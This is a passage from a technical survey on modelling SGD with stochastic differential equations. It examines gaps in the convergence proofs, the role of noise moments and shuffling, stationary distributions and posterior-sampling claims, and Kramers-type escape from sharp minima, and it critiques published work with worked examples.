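Li and colleagues deal with this by mollification. They replace each coefficient of the SDE at x by a weighted average over a ball of radius ε around x, which makes it infinitely differentiable. They then prove the theorem for the smoothed SDE and let ε go to zero. This requires the derivatives of the smoothed coefficients to stay bounded as ε shrinks. Li and colleagues state that they do, but the claim fails for |x|. The smoothed version has a second derivative of about 1.7/ε at 0, because its slope has to change from −1 to +1 within a distance of 2ε. The proof therefore has a gap in the case that mollification was meant to cover. Malladi and colleagues, and Li, Malladi and Arora, assume that Σ^½ is infinitely differentiable and cite mollification as a way to relax this assumption, so their relaxation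 has the same gap.

The gap doesn't matter at order 1 if the loss is smooth. The SDE and SGD are each within a constant times η of gradient flow, so they are also within a constant times η of each other, and proving this doesn't require differentiating Σ^½. Handling the gap at order 2 requires a different argument.

Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, supply one by avoiding the square root altogether. They give every training example its own source of noise. For a finite data set and B = 1, their equation is

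dX = −∇(f + (η/4)|∇f|²)dt + √(η/n) Σᵢ (∇fᵢ(X) − ∇f(X)) dWᵢ,

where the sum runs over the n examples and the Wᵢ are independent one-dimensional Brownian motions. Its covariance is the same as before, so a single solution has the same distribution as the order-2 SDE. But the noise coefficients are now differences of gradients and are as smooth as the losses. In the example with losses x² and 0, the coefficient is x instead of |x|. Reversing the sign of the noise on one side of 0 makes no difference to the distribution, since Brownian motion is symmetric.

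This formulation also describes several runs that use the same minibatches. If two runs of the example start at 1 and −1 and draw the same minibatches, they remain mirror images. The flow of Gess and colleagues preserves this symmetry, but the ordinary SDE breaks it, because with the coefficient |x| the same Brownian motion pushes both runs in the same direction.

Gess and colleagues prove order-2 accuracy under the stricter condition that each example's loss has six bounded derivatives. The first of these is the gradient, which is unbounded for a quadratic loss. The theorem as stated therefore excludes even quadratic losses, and to apply it one again has to alter the loss far from the region that SGD visits.

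### Moments of the noise

SGD's noise need not be Gaussian, but it must not produce extreme values too often. Malladi and colleagues state this precisely. They write the minibatch gradient as ∇f + z/√B, where z has mean 0 and covariance Σ₁, and assume two things:

- bounded moments: for every m there is a constant C such that (E|z|^(2m))^(1/(2m)) ≤ C(1 + |x|) at every batch size
- low skewness: the third moments of z are at most K(x)√B, where K grows no faster than a polynomial.

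The first condition keeps the moments of SGD's iterates finite and controls the remainder in the Taylor expansion. At a fixed batch size, it implies the second condition, low skewness. Low skewness matters as a separate condition when the noise grows as the learning rate shrinks, as it does in the paper's main theorems, which concern SDEs for Adam and RMSprop, two algorithms that rescale each parameter's step.

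A heavy-tailed distribution has infinite moments beyond some order. If the noise has infinite variance, Σ does not exist, so the SDE is undefined. The approximation can also fail when the variance is finite. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. With such noise, the average of x⁴ is infinite after one step of SGD at any learning rate, but can be finite under the SDE.

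Strictly speaking, a finite data set cannot produce heavy tails at a fixed x, because the minibatch gradient takes only finitely many values there. Malladi and colleagues note that if each example's gradient is Lipschitz, both conditions hold at every batch size. The constants may be enormous, though. Suppose that one image in 50,000 has a large gradient and the rest have almost identical ones. At B = 1 the kurtosis of the noise is then about 50,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. SGD needs many times 50,000 steps before the sum of its kicks looks Gaussian, and the SDE is only a good description if the weights barely move in that time. Malladi and colleagues accept that with large constants the higher moments can have effects that the SDE misses. (Whether real gradient noise is like this is an empirical question.)

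The proof requires the step to have finite moments, even if the gradient does not. Some algorithms bound the step by clipping large gradients or by using only the sign of each component. This is why *On the Interaction of Batch Noise* can include an SDE for a sign-based method whose gradient noise has no finite mean. Clipping or taking signs also means that the average step is no longer −η∇f, so the SDE needs a different drift.

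### Independent draws

The swapping argument assumes that SGD is a Markov process, in which the next step depends on the current weights and a fresh random draw, but not on earlier draws. Sampling with replacement satisfies this, and so does a single pass through new examples if f is the average loss over the whole population rather than the training set. Much of deep learning instead uses repeated passes over shuffled data, but developers of large language models often train on most of their text only once, so Perko's claim that practitioners use neither method is too strong.

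Shuffling can greatly change the noise. In the example with two parabolas, SGD with shuffling uses both examples once per epoch, in random order. The noise is +2 for one and −2 for the other, so it almost cancels within an epoch. An epoch multiplies x by (1 − 2η)² and adds only +4η² or −4η². The long-run variance of x at the ends of epochs is about 2η³, compared with about η for independent draws. At η = 0.005, the typical distance from the minimum is therefore 0.0005 instead of 0.07. The SDE overestimates the size of these fluctuations by a factor of 140, even though the example satisfies all the other conditions.

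The cancellation takes longer with a large data set. For CIFAR-10 at B = 128 and η = 0.1, an epoch has 391 steps and lasts about 39 units of continuous time. Over periods much shorter than an epoch, drawing without replacement is almost the same as drawing independently. In directions where the loss curves strongly, the effect of old noise fades well before the epoch ends, so shuffling makes little difference. In directions with curvature far below 1/39, the effect of noise lasts for nearly the whole epoch, and most of the noise cancels. Theories of implicit regularisation rely on the noise in these flat directions.

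Perko's replacement for Brownian motion builds in this memory. The simplest case is single shuffling, where SGD uses the same random order in every epoch. Let S be the length of an epoch in continuous time. Perko takes a Brownian path W on the interval from 0 to S and repeats its increments for ever:

Ŵ(t + jS) = Ŵ(t) + jW(S), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

The term jW(S) appears because Perko measures noise relative to the population's gradient. A finite sample differs from the population in the same way in every epoch, and this difference steadily pushes SGD towards the sample's own minimum.

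If SGD reshuffles between epochs, each epoch uses the same increments in a different order. Perko describes this reordering in continuous time with permutons, which are limits of permutations of ever longer lists. A permuton is a probability distribution on the unit square that describes where each part of the old epoch ends up in the new one. Uniform reshuffling, for example, spreads every part of the old epoch evenly over the new one. Perko proves that random walks with the same increments in different orders converge to a Gaussian process if the permutations converge to a fixed permuton, and that the permuton determines the covariance of the limit.

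This driving process repeats itself, so Itô calculus does not apply to it. Perko instead defines the equation path by path with the Young integral, which works for moderately rough paths, and assumes that the noise covariance does not depend on x. For strongly convex losses and a learning rate that decreases like (1 + t)^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, Perko proves that the solution converges almost surely. This result and the resulting bound on the convergence rate apply to the equation rather than to shuffled SGD itself, but the bound is at least as sharp as earlier bounds for single-shuffle SGD and suggests much better ones for random reshuffling.

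### Functional central limit theorems

Another kind of proof needs weaker conditions but gives no error rate. A functional central limit theorem shows that a whole random path, not just its endpoint, converges in distribution to a diffusion. Lanconelli and Lauria used one for their modified recursion, in which the noise strength stays fixed while the steps shrink. They assume that each example's gradient is Lipschitz and that the second derivatives of Σ are bounded. In one dimension, if a non-negative smooth function Σ has a second derivative of at most λ, the slope of Σ^½ is at most √(λ/2). So Σ^½ is Lipschitz, even if it has kinks like the one in |x|, and the limiting SDE has a unique solution.

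The general theorem behind their proof requires even less:

- the mean and covariance of a step, divided by its length, converge on every bounded region
- a moment of order slightly above 2 is small enough on every bounded region
- the limiting SDE has a unique solution.

This covers the two-weight network with Gaussian noise in its targets. Its SDE has a unique solution that never escapes to infinity. Convergence in distribution involves only bounded test functions, so the extremely rare explosions no longer prevent it.

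The moment condition excludes noise that arrives in rare large jumps. One such process jumps by +1 or −1, with probability h/2 each, in each step of length h, and otherwise stays put. Its steps have the same mean and variance as those of Brownian motion, but however small h becomes, it still makes jumps of size 1 at random times. Li, Malladi and Arora similarly warn that matching means and covariances is not enough, and that a process whose third and fourth moments do not shrink fast enough may have a different continuous limit.

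Researchers who use the SDE sometimes cite such theorems without checking the conditions. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that only multiply matrices, of which the two-weight network is the smallest example. They list the conditions, including Lindeberg's, which says that large kicks contribute a vanishing share of the variance. They write that these conditions must be verified to model SGD with the SDE, but they assume them in their derivation. They also incorrectly describe the SDE as the limit of SGD as η goes to 0. The limitations they mention include the assumptions that the data are independent and that the noise has no heavy tails.

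### The equation as a model

Many users of SDEs consider them useful even when the proof's conditions are not met. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise* calls a model "a deliberately simplified mathematical surrogate tailored to a specific question" and argues that no SDE is universally correct. On this view, researchers prove theorems about the SDE and then test by experiment whether the algorithm behaves as the theorems predict.

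The paper applies this view to the limit on the learning rate. On the loss ax²/2, gradient descent diverges when aη exceeds 2. The drift of the standard SDE is −ax, which pulls x towards 0 at every learning rate, and the order-2 drift pulls even harder. The paper reverses the sign of the order-2 correction and uses the drift

−∇f + (η/2)∇²f∇f,

which is −a(1 − aη/2)x here and turns outwards exactly when aη exceeds 2. The new SDE is still a weak approximation of order 1, but at small η the leading error from its drift is twice that of the standard SDE. It is a worse approximation in the sense of the theorems and a better model for this particular question. The experiments that accompany it train small networks with artificial noise and check whether instability appears, and disappears, as the model predicts.

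In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to training methods that add noise to protect individual examples, where a smaller privacy budget ε means stronger protection. Assuming Gaussian or Student's t gradient noise, they use SDEs to show that the final loss scales as 1/ε² for a private version of SGD and as 1/ε for a version that uses only the signs of the gradients. Experiments on a quadratic loss and on logistic regression with two text data sets reproduce both patterns. This is good evidence for the predicted scaling in those settings, but weaker evidence for the SDE itself, since a different model of the same algorithms could give the same powers of ε.

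## Where does the equation say SGD settles?

With a constant learning rate, SGD usually ends up fluctuating around a minimum, as in the two-parabola example. The SDE describes this final state by its stationary distribution, the distribution of parameters that stays the same as the process continues. This distribution is easy to calculate for a single bowl-shaped minimum. A well-known formula gives it for the whole loss landscape, but only under an assumption about the noise that neural networks violate.

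### Around one minimum

Place the minimum at 0 and suppose that SGD stays so close to it that the loss is nearly quadratic, f(x) = ½xᵀHx, and Σ is nearly constant. The SDE is then

dX = −HX dt + (ηΣ)^½ dW,

an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If all the eigenvalues of the Hessian H are positive, the stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. By Itô's formula, the pull towards the centre reduces its covariance C at the rate HC + CH, while the noise adds ηΣ per unit of time. In the stationary state the two balance:

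HC + CH = ηΣ.

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues hᵢ, the solution is Cᵢⱼ = ηΣᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ). The variance along the i-th eigenvector is therefore ηΣᵢᵢ/(2hᵢ).

Suppose H = diag(1, 10) and η = 0.1. If Σ = I, the SDE gives variances of 0.05 and 0.005, so SGD spreads out more along the flat direction. If Σ = H, the steep direction has ten times as much noise but also ten times the pull toward the minimum, so the variance is 0.05 in both directions. (SGD's actual variance in the steep direction is twice the SDE's in both cases, because ηh₂ = 1 is not small.) The SDE's average loss above the minimum is (η/4) tr Σ, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.275 in the second. This loss depends on H only if Σ does, because greater curvature reduces the variance but raises the loss at a given squared distance from the minimum by the same factor.

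If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's predictions match the true distribution of the data, the Hessian H and the single-example covariance Σ₁ both equal the Fisher information matrix. Then Σ = H/B, and SGD spreads equally in all directions, even if the bowl is elongated.

### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the distribution of the parameters given the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If nf is the negative logarithm of that product, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nf), and near the minimum of f it is a Gaussian with covariance (nH)⁻¹. Mandt and colleagues proposed running SGD at a constant learning rate and treating its iterates as approximate samples from this posterior.

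Inserting C = (nH)⁻¹ into the balance equation gives ηΣ = 2I/n. SGD therefore matches the posterior exactly only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated. For other noise, Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far SGD's distribution is from the posterior. This gives η = 2Bd/(n tr Σ₁), where d is the number of parameters. Even with this learning rate, SGD can get the posterior's shape wrong when the statistical model is correct, the case in which H = Σ₁. If both equal diag(1, 10), the variance is 5.5 times too small in the flat direction and 1.8 times too large in the steep one.

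Replacing the learning rate with the matrix (2B/n)Σ₁⁻¹ removes the mismatch. Mandt and colleagues tested this on two linear regressions and a logistic regression, with at most 11 input features. The matrix reduced the KL divergence from 1,000.9 to 1.8 on protein-structure data and from 18.7 to 0.7 on wine ratings. The covariance of SGD's iterates also agreed closely with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prediction. These results are good evidence for the formula in small models with a single, well-defined minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples has no such minimum, and its Σ₁ has no inverse.

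### Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

Now drop the assumption that SGD stays near one minimum, but suppose that the noise is isotropic and equally strong everywhere, Σ = σ²I. The Fokker–Planck equation becomes

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇f + (ησ²/2)∇p).

The expression in brackets is the probability current with its sign reversed, where the current is the net flow of probability through each point. It is zero everywhere if

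p(x) ∝ exp(−2f(x)/(ησ²)),

provided that the loss rises fast enough far away for the total probability to be finite. Physicists call this a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, here with temperature ησ²/2. Since σ² is inversely proportional to B, the temperature is proportional to η/B.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, use this to compare two minima, a and b. At low temperature, the probabilities of being near them have the ratio

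p_a/p_b = √(det H_b/det H_a) × exp(2(f_b − f_a)/(ησ²)).

(The published exponent is a quarter of this, which does not affect the argument.) If a narrow minimum has loss 0 and curvature 100, and a wide one has loss 0.01 and curvature 1, the process spends about eight times as long in the wide minimum when ησ² = 0.1. When ησ² = 0.001, it spends nearly all its time in the narrow one, because the small difference in loss now outweighs the difference in width.

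If the two minima have the same loss, however, the exponential equals 1 and the temperature drops out. The formula still favours the wider minimum, but by the same amount at every η/B. This limits how well it can explain the effect of η/B in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, since their minima all have nearly the same loss.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also argue that if Σ₁ = H, the average loss around a minimum of zero loss is (η/4B) tr H, so two runs with equal losses but different η/B must be at minima of different width. This relation does not explain how SGD would find the wider minimum, and its assumptions conflict. If non-negative losses average zero, every example's loss is at its own minimum and has zero gradient, so Σ₁ is zero rather than H.

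They did find a link between η/B and width in their experiments. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept those that reached about 100% training accuracy. At higher η/B, the Hessian had a smaller largest eigenvalue and a smaller norm, and validation accuracy was better. Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy even when η and B differed. On handwritten digits with a quarter or half of the labels randomised, the correlation between η/B and the Hessian's norm was −0.58.

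These results have possible explanations other than the temperature formula. The networks trained on clothing images used batch normalisation, so larger weights reduce the measured curvature without changing what the network computes, and noisy steps enlarge those weights. A large learning rate also makes sharp minima unstable, even without noise. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) reports numerical results suggesting that the three-factor relation may fail outside the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered. A relation that treats the Hessian and the gradient covariance as separate factors matched those results better.

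### Currents, and a potential that differs from the loss

A distribution is stationary when as much probability flows into each point as out of it. The probability current can still be nonzero, because probability can circulate, as water can swirl round a basin while its level stays the same. If the current is zero everywhere, the process is in detailed balance, meaning that every movement is as common as its reverse.

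The Gibbs formula can fail even without a current. With H = Σ = diag(1, 10), the current is zero, but the stationary density has circular contours while the loss has elongated elliptical ones. For a quadratic loss, a current appears when HΣ ≠ ΣH. For example, if H = diag(1, 10), η = 0.1, and Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the current circles the minimum once every 4.7 units of continuous time, or about 47 steps. A single run would not look like a loop, because its position along the flat direction decorrelates within about one unit of time.

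In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) write the stationary density as exp(−2BΦ/η) and call Φ the potential. Φ is proportional to the loss only if the noise is isotropic and the same everywhere. When the noise varies with position, the most likely parameters can differ from the minimum of the loss. In one dimension, the density peaks where f′ = −(η/2)Σ′, which moves the peak towards the less noisy side by a distance proportional to η.

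Chaudhari and Soatto go further and claim that SGD's most likely paths in deep networks are closed loops. They assume that the circulating force has zero divergence, so that it runs along the contours of Φ. Their most striking example, in which the path circles a saddle point, adds a rotation directly to the drift. The resulting drift is not the gradient of any loss, so the example doesn't show that SGD can behave this way.

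Their measurements are stronger evidence that the noise is anisotropic than that SGD moves in loops. In small image classifiers, the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of parameters. To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken digit images for 100,000 epochs and found slow periodic components and long-lasting correlations in the weights. An unfinished slow drift would produce similar patterns, and the full gradient was still shrinking, falling by about a factor of three during the run.

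Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, tested the shape of the distribution in a larger network. They continued training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet and plotted its path along the first and thirtieth eigenvectors of the Hessian. The curvature of the loss differed by a factor of about six between these directions, yet the path spread about equally along both. The balance equation predicts this equal spread if Σ is proportional to H, whereas isotropic noise would give variances that differ by a factor of six. The result covers only one plane in one network, but it clearly conflicts with the Gibbs formula.

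Kunin and colleagues also saw noisy rotations when they plotted position against velocity. These rotations are weak evidence for the currents that Chaudhari and Soatto describe, because the experiments used SGD with momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's velocity. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction and thermal noise traces similar rotations, even in equilibrium. Kunin and colleagues also reject closed loops, since oscillations at many unrelated frequencies would almost never return to the same point.

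### When the noise vanishes at the minimum

When a network fits every training example exactly, the noise vanishes and SGD can stop, whereas under the Gibbs formula it would fluctuate forever. In the earlier example with losses x² and 0, the SDE is dX = −X dt + √η |X| dW. Every solution converges to 0 at every learning rate, so all of the stationary distribution's mass is at 0. SGD itself multiplies x by 1 or 1 − 2η at random, so it also converges to 0 if η is below 1.

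Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, analyses a version with many parameters, in which the minimisers form a surface and the noise is Σ = s f(x) I for some constant s. The Fokker–Planck equation then has the solution

p ∝ f^α, with α = −1 − 2/(ηs),

which is infinite on the surface. Whether its total is finite depends on k, the number of directions perpendicular to the surface. Near the surface f grows like the squared distance r², and the volume at distance r grows like r^(k−1), so the total is finite there only if 2α + k > 0. That requires ηs > 4/(k − 2), with k above 2. At higher learning rates, the process keeps fluctuating around the surface, provided that the loss also grows fast enough far away. At lower ones, any stationary distribution lies entirely on the minimisers.

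As the learning rate falls towards the threshold, the distribution collapses onto the surface, with more weight on its flatter parts. Wojtowytsch concludes that this noise selects for a different kind of flatness than constant noise does. For two perpendicular directions with curvatures λ₁ and λ₂, constant noise gives a density proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂). For this noise, the paper replaces the geometric mean √(λ₁λ₂) with the arithmetic–geometric mean. That does not seem to follow from p ∝ f^α. At the threshold, α = −k/2, and averaging f^(−k/2) over the perpendicular directions gives the same preference as constant noise, namely 1/√(λ₁λ₂) for k = 2 and 1/√(det H) in general, with H restricted to those directions.

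The collapse doesn't depend on this point, but Wojtowytsch's model is still a simplification because its noise, unlike real gradient noise, acts in every direction. Noise also persists when a network cannot fit every example, for instance because identical inputs have different labels or weight decay pulls the weights away from a perfect fit.

### Does training last long enough?

Near one minimum, the process settles along a direction of curvature h in about 1/h units of time, or 1/(ηh) steps. The CIFAR-10 run considered earlier lasts about 11,700 units of time, so the process does not settle along directions with curvature below about 10⁻⁴. There are probably many of these, since Huang and Deng describe the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero.

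Kunin and colleagues saw signs of this when they resumed training five image classifiers for ten epochs after their performance had levelled off. In a stationary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the average squared distance from the starting point levels off at 2 tr C, but in these networks it kept growing as a power of the number of steps.

Settling across several basins can take far longer, because the process has to cross the barriers between them. Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, calculate how long for the SDE with constant isotropic noise. With ησ² written as s, the gap between the average loss and its stationary value shrinks like e^(−λt). For a strongly convex loss, λ equals the lower bound μ on the curvature, whatever the learning rate. For a loss with at least two minima and no degenerate critical points, λ at small s is approximately

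λ ≈ a exp(−2H_f/s),

where a is a constant and H_f is the height of the barrier that matters most. In one dimension with one poorer minimum, H_f is the climb from that minimum to the top of the barrier.

In an idealised example with λ = e^(−0.1/s) and σ² = 1, reaching stationarity takes about 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ steps at 0.001. In the strongly convex case, the same reduction in learning rate makes training only about 100 times as long. Shi and colleagues use this contrast to explain why it helps to start with a large learning rate and lower it later. Their theorem about SGD itself holds only up to a fixed horizon T, so it does not show that SGD still follows the SDE after 10⁴⁴ units of time.

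With SGD's real noise, it is uncertain whether the equation ever converges to a stationary distribution. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) proves that stationary distributions exist even when some directions have no noise, but it proves convergence to one only in special cases, such as a constant noise covariance or a modified algorithm with extra noise. It also shows that when η/B is small, probability that starts in a convex bowl gathers around the bowl's minimum and stays there for a while. So for a typical training run, the starting point may matter more than the stationary distribution.

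### The posterior-sampling claim in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether SGD samples from a posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that the strong version of this claim is probably false for real networks. It compares SGD with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size to each step to sample from the posterior. SGLD does so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. SGD has the same problem, and its density also differs from the posterior on small scales, which the paper illustrates with a toy model.

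Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a weaker claim. They model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, where obstacles slow the spread. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, SGD's local steady state is effectively a tempered posterior (proportional to exp(−nf/τ) for some temperature τ), adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. They report experiments that support both the diffusion model and the match with the posterior. The claim is local, so it is compatible with the doubts about mixing time and does not imply that SGD visits different basins in proportion to their posterior probability.

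*From Global to Local* (2025) makes a similar distinction for samplers such as SGLD. They are not guaranteed to sample a network's whole posterior, but in the paper's benchmark they recovered useful information about the posterior near a given solution, which theory does not yet explain. Because these samplers add their own noise, their success is little evidence about ordinary SGD.

Some papers nevertheless start from the global claim. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which studies networks that begin to generalise long after fitting their training data, describes SGD's equilibrium as a tempered posterior. It assumes that the noise covariance varies slowly and that there is noise in every direction. The second assumption fails when parameters outnumber examples, and even together the two assumptions do not guarantee a tempered posterior. For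 example, a constant Σ = H = diag(1, 10) satisfies both, but it gives SGD equal variances in the two directions, whereas the variances of any tempered posterior differ by a factor of ten.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) avoids this difficulty by studying training with SGLD, where the noise is isotropic by design. It also points out that the order of two limits matters. If the noise is zero from the start, the network follows gradient flow, and its final state can depend on where it started. If training time goes to infinity with nonzero noise, and the noise then goes to zero, the result is a limit of the posterior, which does not depend on the starting point.

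## How does it explain escape from a minimum?

If SGD rarely has time to reach a stationary distribution over several basins, it matters which basins it leaves quickly. A popular explanation for why SGD finds flat minima is that noise drives it out of sharp ones sooner. The calculation behind this explanation uses a method that the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940 to work out how long thermal noise takes to carry a particle out of a potential well. Researchers have applied it to the SDE, with the loss as the potential.

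### Kramers' problem

Take a single parameter, a minimum at a, and a barrier with its top at b and height Δf = f(b) − f(a). Suppose that escape is rare. The process then has time to settle inside the basin before it leaves, so its density p is nearly stationary and the probability current is nearly zero. By the Fokker–Planck equation,

f′p + (η/2)(Σp)′ = 0,

so log(Σp) falls at the rate 2f′/(ηΣ) on the way up. Between a and b, Σp shrinks by a factor of e^V, where

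V = ∫ₐᵇ 2f′(x)/(ηΣ(x)) dx.

The escape rate is proportional to the density near b, so the mean escape time is of order e^V. Each stretch of the climb adds to V an amount proportional to its slope divided by the noise there.

If the noise is constant, V = 2Δf/(ηΣ). Curvature then matters only through the factor in front of the exponential, which Kramers' formula supplies:

τ ≈ 2π/√(f″(a)|f″(b)|) × exp(2Δf/(ηΣ)).

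In several dimensions, with isotropic noise, the escape time is proportional to 1/√(det H), where H is the Hessian at the minimum. If one basin is twice as sharp as another in a single direction and has the same saddle point, the process escapes from it about 1.4 times faster. If it is twice as sharp in 20 directions, the process escapes about 1,000 times faster. So the process can strongly favour flat basins even when the noise is constant.

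The formula describes the limit of small η for a fixed number of parameters d. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* points out that in deep learning d is often about 10⁶ and η about 10⁻⁴, so their product is large. According to the paper, there was no known theory for that case.

### Noise that follows the curvature

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, replace constant noise with noise of covariance Σ = H/B, which holds when a model's predictions match the true distribution of the data. If the curvature along the escape route is h, the exponent becomes V = 2BΔf/(ηh), so greater curvature now lowers the exponent. With Δf = 0.5 and η/B = 0.1, V is 10 for h = 1 and 5 for h = 2. The process therefore leaves the sharper basin about e⁵ ≈ 150 times sooner.

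This is the core of Xie and colleagues' claim that SGD favours flat minima exponentially. The exponent also includes the batch size B. At h = 1, increasing B tenfold raises V from 10 to 100, which is why they argue that large-batch training cannot search for flat minima in a realistic time.

The curvature cannot equal h all the way up, because it is negative at the top of the barrier. Their theorem therefore uses both ends of the climb:

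V = (2BΔf/η)(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|).

Here h_a and h_b are the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle point in the escape direction, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Setting s = 1 gives the simpler formula. If s = ½ and |h_b| = 1, raising h_a from 1 to 2 lowers V only from 10 to 7.5. The process then leaves the sharper basin about 12 times sooner, compared with about 150 times under the simpler formula.

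Another difficulty is that the curvature passes through zero somewhere on the way up. Noise with covariance |f″|/B would vanish at that point while the loss still slopes back towards the minimum, so in one dimension the process could never get past it and the escape time would be infinite. The theorem avoids this because it assumes the loss is one parabola around the minimum and another around the saddle point, so that the curvature jumps from h_a to h_b. Real gradient noise need not vanish where the curvature is zero, but if it doesn't, Σ = H/B cannot hold along the whole path.

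The evidence for the relation is good near a minimum. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of Σ and H. On another data set, Σ was 1.004 times H/B. But the relation should fail for a network that fits its data almost perfectly. If a classifier gives every correct label a probability of 1 − ε, its gradients are proportional to ε, so Σ₁ is proportional to ε², whereas H is proportional to ε.

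Xie and colleagues also measured escape times on a ten-dimensional test function and in small networks trained on four data sets, with 100 runs per setting. The logarithm of the escape time grew linearly with B, with 1/η and with 1/k, where k is the factor by which they increased the sharpness. To increase it, they replaced f(x) with f(√k x), which multiplies the Hessian by k and leaves the barrier height unchanged.

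However, SGD on f(√k x) at learning rate η takes the same steps as SGD on f at learning rate kη, with x rescaled by √k. The sharpness test therefore repeats the learning-rate test, and it would give the same straight line for any gradient noise, whether or not Σ follows H. The experiments support an exponential dependence on B/η, but they do not show that SGD leaves the sharper of two basins in the same landscape exponentially sooner.

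### Noise that follows the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, study the squared-error loss. Each example's gradient is then its prediction error times the gradient of the network's output. If the squared errors are uncorrelated with the output gradients, the noise near a minimum is approximately

Σ(x) = 2f(x)H/B,

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise gets stronger as SGD climbs. It also doesn't vanish where the curvature changes sign, because it depends on the output gradients, which Mori and colleagues take to be roughly constant within the basin.

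Inserting this into the integral gives V = (B/(ηh)) log(f(b)/f(a)), so the escape time is of order

(f(b)/f(a))^(B/(ηh)).

The escape time now depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum, not on their difference. For h = 1 and η/B = 0.1 again, and a barrier of height 0.5, climbing from a loss of 0.5 to 1 takes a time of order 2¹⁰, about 1,000, while climbing from 0.01 to 0.51 takes a time of order 51¹⁰, about 10¹⁷. With Σ = h/B, both times would be of order e¹⁰, about 22,000. At a minimum with zero loss there is no noise, so the escape time is infinite.

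The exponent in the full formula is B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2, where n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. Basins with more such directions are less stable, and when n is at least 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 22 in this example, no basin is stable under the formula. Above the same threshold, Wojtowytsch's process keeps fluctuating around the minimisers instead of collapsing onto them.

Mori and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both, the total noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on. Because barrier crossings are hard to detect in a network, they tested the escape formula by measuring how long the loss took to exceed a threshold.

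In linear regression, and in a network with ten hidden units that sorted digits into odd and even, the time the loss took to reach a threshold grew as a power of that threshold, with exponents close to the predicted ones. For the network, n was set to 9 to get a good fit, after being estimated at around 10. These results are good evidence about how the loss fluctuates within a basin, but only indirect evidence about barriers, since linear regression has none.

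*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) tested escape from a basin in a two-parameter simulation. Over 100 runs of 500 steps, noise that grew with the loss could reproduce SGD's success rate in escaping, but constant noise could not.

### Noise in the sharp directions

The direction of the noise matters as well as its strength. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so by Itô's formula the expected loss at first rises at the rate (η/2) tr(HΣ). Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018) use this rate in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* to compare kinds of noise with the same total variance tr Σ. Suppose one direction out of 100 has curvature 100, the rest are flat, and tr Σ = 1. Then tr(HΣ) is 1 for isotropic noise and 100 for noise that acts only in the sharp direction.

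Zhu and colleagues call the expected rise in the loss "escaping efficiency", but it describes only the first moments after the start, not the time to escape. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the average loss later levels off at (η/4) tr Σ above the minimum, however the noise is aligned. Zhu and colleagues connect the rise to escape through Markov's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching a given loss. A small rise therefore makes quick escape unlikely, but a large one does not guarantee it. The alignment helps escape only if the way out lies in a sharp direction.

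Their experiments do show that alignment matters. In a two-parameter example with a sharp and a flat minimum of equal loss, they started at the sharp one and ran 500 steps with different kinds of noise, all with the same total variance. Runs with noise along the sharpest direction reached the flat minimum most often, and runs with isotropic noise reached it much less often.

They then trained a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters on 1,000 correctly labelled clothing images and 200 randomly labelled ones. Full-batch gradient descent brought it to nearly zero training loss in 3,000 steps. From there, SGD and artificial noise aligned with the Hessian moved the network to flatter regions with better test accuracy. Isotropic noise of the same total variance did not, and neither did noise that kept SGD's variance in each parameter but dropped the covariances.

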